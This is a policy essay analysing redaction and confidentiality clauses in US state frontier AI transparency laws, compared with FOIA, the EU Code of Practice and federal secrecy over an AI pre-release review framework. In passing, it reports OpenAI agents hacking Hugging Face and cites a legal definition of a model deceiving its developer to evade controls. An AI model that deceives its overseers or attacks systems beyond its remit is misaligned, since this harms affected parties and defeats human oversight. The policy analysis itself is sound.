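# Designing Exemptions to Frontier AI Transparency Laws

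## What the laws require developers to publish and let them withhold

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies behind the most powerful AI models to publish how they test those models for catastrophic risk and what they do about the results. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws. Each contains an exemption that lets companies redact passages from the documents they publish to protect trade secrets or security. The wording of the exemption matters because the details that best show how dangerous a model is, such as how it could help someone build a pathogen or how its safeguards failed in testing, are often the ones a company has the best reason or excuse to withhold.

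The laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

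The case for making companies publish is that legislators are short of evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the resulting dilemma, in which early rules may entrench bad policy and waiting may leave the public exposed. California responded by leaving the design of safety practices to the companies, requiring them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and having government bodies verify their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026) also treats mandated transparency as the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Because these laws put few direct limits on what a company may build, their success depends on what readers learn from the disclosures, and every redaction reduces what they can learn.

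### Three laws from one template

California was the first of the three states to enact a frontier AI transparency law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and then convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described the successor bill, SB 53, as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Newsom approved SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The other two states have used its text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as a template.

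New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version closely follows California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 and replaces the December text. The December text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), remains useful because its drafters handled redaction differently.

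Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the consultancy KPMG dates to mid-2026. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers need not publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until January 1, 2028. It sets no later date for model reports, so the duty to produce them appears to begin a year before the duty to publish the framework on which part of those reports depends.

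| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Framework due from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
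| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |
| First public summary of incidents | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

### Two documents for the public, two for the state

Developers must publish two kinds of document. The first is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including the company's capability thresholds, its mitigations, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks from using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. California and Illinois require the company to describe how it "approaches" these topics, while New York's codified text, the New York State Senate's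 *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

The second is the transparency report, which a company must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may put all this in a system card, the long technical document that companies already publish with a new model. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format.

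Developers send two further documents only to the state. A developer must report any "critical safety incident" within the deadlines above. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Every three months by default, a large developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

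The definition of an incident is narrow, so developers can withhold some events without needing an exemption. It covers death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack that OpenAI's models carried out this year. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, called this a mistake.

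The two pairs of documents have quite different secrecy rules. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its Public Records Act. New York's amended RAISE Act also exempts them from public records disclosure, and Illinois exempts them from its state Freedom of Information Act. These exemptions cover every such document, so nobody has to show that a particular incident report contains a secret. The public gets only a yearly report in which the state pools and anonymises the incidents it has reviewed. The published documents fall under the redaction clause, which requires the company to cite a reason for withholding information.

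### The redaction clause, phrase by phrase

The clause's wording is nearly identical in the three states. One of its two sentences grants a power, and the other attaches conditions to it.

When a frontier developer "publishes documents to comply with this section", it "may make redactions". These redactions are self-executing, meaning they take effect on the company's own decision, without an official's prior approval.

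A redaction must be "necessary to protect" one of the interests listed in the law, but none of the three laws defines "necessary". On a strict reading, a company may cut a passage only if publishing it would harm the protected interest and no smaller cut would prevent that harm. On a loose reading, the cut only has to help protect the interest. Both readings would let a company withhold a password, but they may lead to different results for a model's score on a test of virology knowledge. The score could in principle help a malicious user choose between models, which might satisfy the loose reading, but a company would struggle to show that withholding it makes anyone safer.

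Lawyers call the list that follows an enumerated exemption, meaning a closed set of reasons, or grounds, for withholding information. It has five grounds, and developers cannot withhold information that fits none of them.

Trade secrets are the first category of information that developers may withhold, but they must be "the frontier developer's" own. A secret belonging to a supplier or an outside evaluator may not qualify. The laws do not define "trade secret". New York's 2025 text had a definition, which required that the information draw economic value from not being generally known and that its owner take reasonable steps to keep it secret.

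The second ground is cybersecurity and, like the first, it covers only the developer's own. It conflicts with the publication duty because one of the ten framework topics is how the company protects unreleased model weights. The company must describe its defences but may redact whatever would weaken them, and the statute gives no guidance on which details it must publish and which it may withhold.

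The third ground is public safety, with no limit on whose safety or what kind of threat counts. New York's 2025 text allowed this ground only as far as a developer could "reasonably predict such risks", but the amended law dropped that qualification. The fourth ground is the national security of the United States. The company makes that judgement too, and nothing in the clause requires a government official to have classified the information or even looked at it.

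The last ground for redaction is compliance with "any federal or state law". A confidentiality agreement with a business partner should not count, because it is a contract, and neither should a foreign statute. Under a closing provision of California's SB 53, however, the Act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body. A secrecy term in such a contract could therefore override a publication duty without the developer having to rely on the redaction clause.

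The list does not cover material that a company might want to withhold because it is embarrassing, exposes the company to lawsuits, or is commercially sensitive without being a trade secret. Illinois appears to have left out the last of these deliberately. Its audit provision protects "trade secrets and confidential business information" when an outside auditor reads the unredacted documents, while the redaction clause in the same section mentions only trade secrets. The list also omits personal privacy, which the 2025 New York text included, though a company could often withhold personal information under other privacy laws.

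A developer that redacts must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published document. "Character" presumably means the kind of information removed, and "justification" the ground for removing it and why that ground applies. The wording leaves unclear whether a developer must describe each redaction separately or may cover many in one general statement. The duty also applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This limit is reasonable because an explanation can itself reveal the secret. For example, writing "we removed the name of the unpatched server" reveals that an unpatched server exists. But the developer decides how far the limit goes, so it judges both what to redact and how much to explain.

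CCIA, a trade association for the computer and communications industries, objected even to this light duty. It argued that making developers justify redactions works less well than not requiring them to disclose trade secrets, cybersecurity information or other confidential material in the first place. That would be simpler for the companies, but readers would lose the redactions that show them something is missing and roughly what sort of thing it is. They would then be unable to tell a thorough report from a thin one.

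The final condition is that the developer "retain the unredacted information for five years". The clause sets no start date for the five years and does not require the developer to show the retained text to anyone. New York's 2025 version was stronger on both points. Companies had to keep the full protocol for as long as the model remained in use plus five years, and had to give state officials access on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Illinois applies this longer period to its audit reports and the five-year period to everything else.

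### What the clause leaves out

The clause lacks some provisions found in older secrecy laws. It does not assign the burden of proof, so it does not specify which side must prove its case or lose. If the California Attorney General sued over a redaction, a court could require the state to prove the redaction unnecessary or the company to prove it necessary. The legislature did assign the burden in SB 53's whistleblower protections. Once an employee shows that protected activity contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway.

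The laws also lack a segregability rule, which would require a company to release everything it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. The word "necessary" arguably implies such a rule, since cutting a whole page to protect one number is more than necessary. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on a court adopting the strict reading.

The clause also does not appoint a reviewer. In California only the Attorney General can sue, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. A journalist or rival laboratory that suspects a developer of overclaiming (withholding information that does not meet the stated ground) can do little under these statutes except complain to the state. Developers can be penalized for failing to publish a "compliant document", which a badly over-redacted framework arguably is not, but only if someone in government decides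 to pursue the matter.

Finally, the clause never requires a company to restore what it redacted. A detail that would help an attacker in the week of a model's release may be harmless once the company has fixed the flaw or withdrawn the model.

New York could fix some of this without a new statute. The amended Act lets the responsible office make implementing rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including having companies send it their frameworks. California's law grants no comparable general power, though its emergency office may make rules on a narrower matter, the federal incident-reporting standards that companies may follow instead of the state's.

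### How the Freedom of Information Act works

The obvious way to seek the missing parts is through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the main American law on access to government records, which Congress passed in 1966. Anyone may ask a federal agency for records without explaining why. The agency must search for them and hand over what it finds, unless one of nine exemptions applies.

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified for national defence or foreign policy reasons. Exemption 2 covers internal personnel rules, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires the agency to keep secret. Exemption 4, the most similar to the AI laws' first ground, protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from outside. The remaining exemptions cover internal deliberations and legal advice (5),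 personal privacy (6), certain law enforcement records (7), reports on the supervision of banks (8), and geological data about wells (9).

A requester who gets a refusal can appeal within the agency and then sue in federal court. The judge considers the matter afresh, may read the disputed records in private, and places the burden of proof on the agency. The agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Since 2016, in most cases, it may withhold exempt material only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm the interest the exemption protects. During a lawsuit the agency usually produces a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, which lists each item withheld and the exemption claimed for it. The general term for such a list is a redaction log.

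A records dispute now in court, which happens to concern AI, shows how withholding works in practice. In August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested records of a White House framework for reviewing advanced models before release, then sued to enforce the request, as Allen (2026) explained on the group's behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. A first batch of 132 pages arrived by mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found them almost entirely blank apart from the names of two officials. The parties then narrowed the request to four categories. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, replying for itself and three other agencies, said it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and could separate out nothing for release. The Information's *Trump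 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

This is a poor result for transparency. But the refusal came with an index, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) uses it to describe a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026, which the government withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5. So the requester knows that the document exists, its length, the date on it and which three legal claims it has to defeat, and it can challenge those claims before a judge. The AI laws guarantee the reader of a redacted safety framework none of this except some description of what was removed.

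FOIA is also slow. Adam Marshall writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process a simple request. Frontier developers may release several models in that time. FOIA's rules on proof and separation are therefore a better model for an AI law than its timetable.

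### The author of the document is also its censor

Lawmakers can borrow only so much from FOIA when they design exemptions to frontier AI transparency laws, because under FOIA an agency withholds records that already exist. Officials wrote the memo or inspection report to run the agency, usually before anyone asked for it, and FOIA does not require them to write anything new. A dispute over a redaction therefore concerns a fixed text, and the judge can compare the redacted page with the original to see what the agency removed.

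A frontier developer both writes the document for publication and redacts it, so it can leave information out without redacting anything. Suppose a large developer tests whether its new model helps novices with a step in making a pathogen, and the result is worrying but below the company's own threshold. The law requires "summaries" of the assessment and its results. The company could describe the test and the score, redact the details that would help an attacker, and explain the redactions. Or it could write only that it assessed biological risk in line with its framework and found the risk to be within acceptable limits. The second version contains no redactions, so the company does not have to describe or justify what it left out, and there is no unredacted original to retain.

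The analogy to FOIA partly holds. A developer's raw test results exist, as an agency's files do, and a regulator with the power to demand them could compare them with the published summary. Officials also sometimes write less down because of FOIA. The difference is one of degree, but it is large, because a government has to keep records to function, while a company does not need a public safety report to operate.

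Every condition on redaction, whether a log, a burden of proof or a reviewer, makes redacting material harder relative to leaving it out from the start. Unless the law also discourages leaving it out, a stricter exemption could produce documents with fewer redactions but less information. The three laws do discourage omission to some extent. They set a list of topics, New York requires detail, and all three prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except where the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A vague sentence about acceptable limits would probably comply with all of these rules.

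The New York State Senate's abandoned text went further. It would have prohibited knowing and materially misleading "omissions" as well as statements. It would also have required developers to record the specific tests they ran and the results, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. This recordkeeping duty would have created, inside the company, something like the fixed record that FOIA presupposes. Neither provision is in the law that takes effect in January.

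## Deciding what the public, the regulator and the auditor each see

A drafter should decide which outsiders have a right to read a company's internal records before choosing the grounds for redaction, because the harm a disclosure does depends on who receives it. A step-by-step account of how a model helped a novice grow a pathogen would be dangerous on a website but much less so in the hands of a state biosecurity officer, who may also be best placed to judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough.

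The five grounds in the state laws differ in how strongly they justify withholding information from a regulator. A trade secret normally keeps its legal protection when a company shows it to an official bound to confidentiality, and the public safety ground is also much weaker for such a reader. Cybersecurity details are riskier to share, because an intruder who breaks into the agency could find every developer's defences in one place. National security and other federal law may rule out disclosure even to a regulator, because many state officials have no security clearance. If a law has one list of grounds for all readers, its drafter will tend to write the list with the most dangerous reader in mind, and officials will then see no more than the public does.

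CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus in state bills and abroad that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. There is much less agreement on who should get the full text.

| | Public | Regulator | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Redacted framework and transparency report | The published versions, plus incident reports and internal-use summaries | None required |
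| New York, 2025 text | Redacted safety protocol | Full protocol on request, minus what federal law requires the company to withhold | None required |
| New York, as amended | Redacted framework and transparency report | The published versions, plus incident reports and internal-use summaries | None required |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Redacted framework, transparency report and audit report | The published versions, plus incident reports and internal-use summaries | All unredacted versions |
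| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where necessary | Full framework and model report, minus what national security law requires the company to withhold | No audit of the documents |

The three states share a redaction clause that applies when a developer "publishes" a document, so it gives developers no express right to redact what they send to the state. This matters little at present because none of the three laws requires developers to send their full framework to anyone in government, so officials read the redacted copy on the developer's website.

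### Illinois gives the auditor more than the state

The Illinois General Assembly went furthest in giving an outsider access to unredacted documents. A large developer must hire an auditor each year, and the auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including the unredacted version of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, keep them confidential and take no copies away, and it may restrict note-taking. These rules reduce the risk of a leak, but they are hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", since auditors ordinarily keep working papers to support their conclusions. An auditor without notes will also struggle to write the detailed assessment of internal controls that the Act requires.

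The audit covers compliance with the whole section on frameworks and reports, including its redaction clause. The auditor can therefore compare a published page with the original and assess whether the redaction was necessary. The Act gives nobody else outside the company this right, although the evaluator METR has reviewed some companies' redactions by agreement with them.

The state receives a redacted version of the audit report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If those officials ask for access, the Act grants it "with redactions", on the same grounds as before. If an auditor concludes that a company cut a worrying test result without good reason, the company could therefore redact the passage of the audit report that describes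 the result. It would have to claim that this redaction was necessary too, but officials would have no unredacted report to check the claim against. The Attorney General could presumably obtain one in a lawsuit, but would have to decide whether to sue before reading it.

The Act also exempts from public-records requests "any unredacted version" of the audit report in the state's possession, though none of its provisions gives the state an unredacted version. The drafters may have been providing for copies obtained in an investigation, or they may have started from a text that gave officials fuller access and kept the exemption when they narrowed that access. New York's 2025 law contained a very similar sentence on access, with one important difference.

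### New York wrote a right of access and then dropped it

MultiState's *The RAISE Act* describes an earlier version of New York's bill, under which the public would get a redacted safety protocol and the attorney general could read the unredacted one. The text that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 kept this arrangement by setting two standards for redaction. New York State's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* allowed "appropriate redactions" in the published copy. According to a summary on JD Supra, these covered public safety, trade secrets, the privacy of employees and customers, and other confidential or legally controlled information. When the attorney general or the state's homeland security division asked for the protocol, however, the company could redact "only to the extent required by federal law", so it could not withhold a passage from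 them merely because it contained a trade secret.

New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amending bill as introduced in January, removed the second standard by repealing the earlier article and replacing it with California's single redaction clause. It gave officials no express right to see an unredacted framework. They receive incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but both can contain little detail. Under the bill, an incident report includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

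The new office in the Department of Financial Services could recover some of the lost access by using its power to consider requiring companies to submit their frameworks. The redaction clause covers only documents that a company publishes, so a rule could arguably demand the full text. A company might answer that its "framework" is the document on its website and that it owes the office nothing more, so the rule should explicitly say "unredacted".

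The secrecy rules also have a gap. The bill exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public-records law but does not mention frameworks. An unredacted framework in the office's files would be protected only by that law's general exemptions, which cover trade secrets and information that could endanger life or safety. Those exemptions may well be enough, but companies would want to know before they sent anything, so the office should settle the question when it writes the rule.

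### The European Union sends the full version to the regulator

Developers voluntarily sign the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory whose models pose systemic risk gives the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models, its full safety framework within five business days of confirming the framework. It also submits a full model report by the time it puts the model on the market. The Code allows redactions in the model report only where national security law requires them. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that it receives.

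Signatories owe the public much less. They publish summarised versions of the two documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may remove whatever would undermine their safety measures or reveal sensitive commercial information, which is a wider category than trade secrets. EU officials may therefore read test results that state officials in California and New York cannot demand under the new laws. Readers in California, however, are entitled to a published framework whether or not anyone thinks publication is necessary.

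### What happens to a document once the state holds it

Anyone can request records from an American state agency, so when a law gives regulators more information than the public, a competitor might obtain a company's confidential filing unless the law exempts it from disclosure. All three states therefore exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws. Illinois also exempts employee reports and the auditor's working papers.

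These exemptions cover whole documents, so they protect even an incident report that contains only a date and a paragraph that would embarrass the company. A drafter who wants companies to file candidly has good reason to promise confidentiality in advance, but could limit that promise to a filing's detailed annexes and leave the basic facts of an incident available to the public on request.

An exemption from records requests does not prevent leaks or theft. Illinois requires its officials to take "all necessary precautions" to limit internal-use reports to people with a specific need to know, and New York's bill specifies "all reasonable precautions". Neither provision covers incident reports. In January 2024, intruders got into a system in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept chemical plants' security plans. The agency found no evidence that they had taken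 data, but it warned the companies that the intruders might have had access to it. A state could lower this risk by having officials read the most sensitive passages at the company's office and keep no copy, as Illinois allows for auditors. But officials would then have no record of their own if the company later changed its account.

Governments can use a confidential report in more ways when they share it, but it can also leak from more places. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports over an existing platform for financial regulators. Narayan points out that laboratories often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Narayan also notes that most of the OpenAI agents that hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July were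 instances of an unreleased research model. Because a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model, the confidential summaries may be the only official notice of an unreleased one.

New York's bill lets its office send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities." Illinois allows only incident reports to be shared, and its list of recipients includes the federal government and "appropriate State agencies" but does not name other states. New York's bill keeps a shared report exempt under New York's public-records law, but that law does not bind agencies outside the state. A receiving state without a matching exemption might have to release a report that New York would withhold, so a sharing agreement needs to settle which state's secrecy rules apply.

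### When the government is the one withholding

The case for confidential filing depends on officials telling the public what they safely can. The federal government's conduct this year gives some reason to doubt that they will. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, developers would voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, and the order disclaims mandatory licensing. The summary adds that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and scrutiny on national security grounds.

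The order classifies the tests of a model's cyber capabilities and the threshold at which a model is covered, but not the framework itself, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House finished the framework around the start of August but declined to publish it. An official told Axios that the material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access to them.

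Even then, some details leaked. On August 4, the day the White House went over the framework with companies, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported how the framework defined a covered model and that it excluded open models, citing people briefed on the meetings. The public learned only parts of the framework, through unnamed sources, and had no text to check them against.

Some critics accepted that part of the programme should stay secret but thought the administration was withholding too much. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked for the framework to be published. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*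 (2026) argued that Congress needs the full text while it writes its own rules for frontier models.

Protect Democracy, whose lawsuit the previous section introduced, asked four agencies on August 7 for the framework's text, participants and legal basis, and for the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. El-Mallawany told the court in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the group had received none of this information by September 1. One office had cited limited resources, another had objected to receiving the request as an attachment, and two had not acknowledged it. Protect Democracy's lawyers argued in *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the framework appeared to be unclassified, citing the government's reported remarks and its sharing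 of the text with private companies.

Bot Mutiny reported that the government nevertheless invoked the exemption for classified information when it refused on October 30, warning of "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified the document after August, or the text may repeat parts of the classified threshold. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the claim by early November.

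Twenty-eight of the 30 withheld records in the index are messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners could use a model before release. The government withheld these partly as confidential commercial information, because it had drawn the partners from customer lists that companies had submitted. A protection meant for companies' business information thus covered the government's own decision about who gets early access to a powerful model. The government also relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress passed to encourage companies to share data on threats. A state agency could similarly stretch an exemption for submitted reports to cover its own conclusions about an incident. To prevent this, the exemption should cover what the company submitted and expressly exclude what officials decided based on it.

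### Whether confidential filing adds to public disclosure or replaces it

The main advantage of a confidential tier is that it lets someone outside the company see the details without revealing them to attackers. It would also help states enforce existing duties. All three states prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but an attorney general who can read only the published summary will struggle to tell whether it is misleading. If companies had to file the full assessment, the attorney general's office could detect when a company had written a vague public paragraph to avoid having to redact anything, provided that someone there read both.

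The objection is that access for officials may come to replace access for everyone else. A company that has filed a full report can argue that the public no longer needs one, and officials who have the information may feel less need to press for its release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites a report that, days after signing the executive order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models, to stop issuing public reports of its assessments. If the report is right, the public lost a source of information just as the government was arranging to see more. The European Code also fits the pattern, since it combines the fullest filing duty with the weakest publication duty.

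This evidence is suggestive at best. The administration might have stopped the reports anyway, and the Code's negotiators had many reasons to keep the public version short. Illinois points the other way, because it gave auditors the originals and also added the audit report to what the public receives. New York's 2025 text likewise combined a published protocol with full access for officials. Drafters seem able to limit the risk of displacement, and the gain in detail justifies a confidential tier where the law keeps the duty to publish separate from the duty to file.

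De Mooy offers a workable division of the material, modelled on export controls. The US government has long published the technical thresholds that trigger those controls, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For model reviews, De Mooy would keep specific technical findings secret but publish yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided, with prompt notice of any restriction. In a state law, the same division would let a developer send the details of a pathogen test to the regulator but require it to publish that the test took place, whether the model crossed the company's threshold and what the company did next.

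A filing can also falsely reassure the public. De Mooy notes that government incentives could let companies say their models completed the federal review. Outsiders could not judge the value of that statement because they cannot see what the review requires. A small state office might receive hundreds of pages about a model and lack the staff to read them before the model is released. The law should therefore specify that filing a document with the state does not satisfy any duty to publish it, and should bar companies from presenting the state's receipt of a filing as approval of the model.

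## Defining the trade secret ground

Even when officials or auditors receive the full text of a safety report, the public sees only what the company chooses not to redact. Of the five grounds for redaction in the state laws, trade secrets may be the easiest to claim too broadly, because none of the laws defines the term. A court would probably use the definition in general trade secret law, which covers far more than source code and secret formulas.

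### What counts as a trade secret

To qualify as a trade secret, information must generally meet three conditions. It must be secret, meaning that people outside the company do not generally know it. It must be valuable because it is secret, so the company would lose an advantage if a rival learned it. And the company must have taken reasonable steps to protect it, such as by limiting which employees can see it. The California and federal definitions both follow this pattern, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

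None of these conditions concerns subject matter. Hattingh writes in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025) that almost any information can qualify, including research ideas, business strategies and knowledge of what does not work. Companies have claimed trade secrecy for the chemicals used in fracking, the ingredients of cigarettes, the diversity of their workforces and the algorithms that US courts have used in sentencing.

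Frontier developers can easily meet the condition on protection because they already guard their systems against rivals and thieves. xAI told the court that it takes several measures to keep its secrets from competitors, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The condition on value limits claims more, provided that courts read it to mean value to a competitor. If a safeguard fails in testing, the company has an argument for keeping the details secret when rivals could use them to avoid the same mistake. That argument is much weaker if publication would only make customers think less of the model. A definition that spelled out this difference would rule out many weak claims.

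### How much of a safety report could qualify

Training methods have the strongest claim to trade secret protection. A safeguard may work because of how the company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and a rival could copy the technique from a good description. Test procedures also fit the definition easily, since trade secret law covers methods and processes of all kinds.

Figures on computing power are less obvious candidates for trade secret protection. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that disclosing the share of computing power a company devotes to its internal models could reveal its research strategy. Describing how an internal model relates to the company's public ones could also alert competitors to a new training run well before the resulting model is released.

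Hattingh adds that the fact that a developer is pursuing or has achieved a capability could itself be a trade secret. This is the most troubling item for a transparency law, because readers cannot ask about a dangerous capability if they don't know it exists. Companies often disclose such secrets voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues note that before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic published detailed benchmark results and reported a significant leap in the model's cyber capabilities. A company cannot claim secrecy for what it has announced, but trade secret law does not stop it from withholding alarming capabilities while announcing impressive ones.

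The xAI lawsuit shows how a court treats such claims. It concerns AB 2013, a separate California law that requires generative AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, xAI claims as its secret its judgements about which datasets to use and how to use them.

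In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But as PPC Land recounts, xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or differed meaningfully in size from its competitors', or that it cleaned its data in a distinctive way. xAI asked a federal appeals court on November 18 to reverse the decision, and *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) found no ruling as of November 28. xAI had to describe its secret to a judge, and its first attempt failed because the description was too vague. A developer redacting its own safety report faces no such test unless the state sues, so an equally vague claim would usually succeed.

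### How FOIA's commercial exemption widened

Courts have debated similar claims for fifty years under FOIA's Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information as well as trade secrets. In its FOIA guide, the Department of Justice describes the commercial category as much larger and the subject of most cases. The state AI laws protect only trade secrets, so they leave out this larger category.

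One example can be applied to all of them. Hattingh imagines an efficient new safety test that a rival could reproduce from its "basic premise". Suppose a developer invents such a test, and it measures in one day whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen. Other developers need six weeks. Knowing the method would not help an attacker, so the security grounds do not apply. But outsiders cannot judge the reported result without knowing roughly how the test works. The developer has filed a description of the test with a federal agency, and a journalist requests it.

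In *National Parks v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that an agency could withhold commercial information as "confidential" if disclosure would impair the government's ability to obtain such information in future or substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it. Under the second part, withholding the pathogen test would require evidence of substantial competitive harm. Disclosure would probably not meet that standard if it only saved a rival testing costs that are small compared with the cost of training a model, but it might if it let the rival release its model nearly six weeks sooner.

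*Public Citizen v. FDA* (1983) concerned the other category, trade secrets. Until then, most courts had treated almost anything that gave a competitive advantage as a trade secret. The D.C. Circuit limited the term to a "secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process, or device" that a company uses to make or process goods and that results from innovation or substantial effort. It also required a direct relationship between the secret and the "productive process". Another appeals court adopted this definition in 1990, reasoning that the broader one left the commercial information category with nothing to cover.

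It is unclear whether the pathogen test meets the narrow definition. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit held that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets because they related to the finished product and not to how the manufacturer made it. A test of a finished model looks similar. But in 1999 a California federal court accepted "compliance testing" of a medical catheter as a trade secret. The developer could also run its test repeatedly during training and adjust the model in response, which would make the test part of production. The test probably meets the definition if it is built into training, but probably not if the developer runs it only on the finished model before release.

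Under FOIA, an agency that lost on this point could still argue for withholding the test as confidential commercial information. That argument would not be available under an AI law that exempts only trade secrets, so the narrow definition would matter much more in such a law than it does in FOIA.

In *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992), the requester wanted safety reports that a nonprofit serving nuclear power companies had given to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The D.C. Circuit kept the harm test for information that companies must submit, but let agencies withhold volunteered information whenever the company did not customarily make such information public. The developer of the pathogen test would win without proving harm if it had volunteered the description, perhaps during a voluntary federal review. A reasonable argument for this rule is that companies that fear publication may stop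 volunteering information, but that argument does not apply to reports that a law compels.

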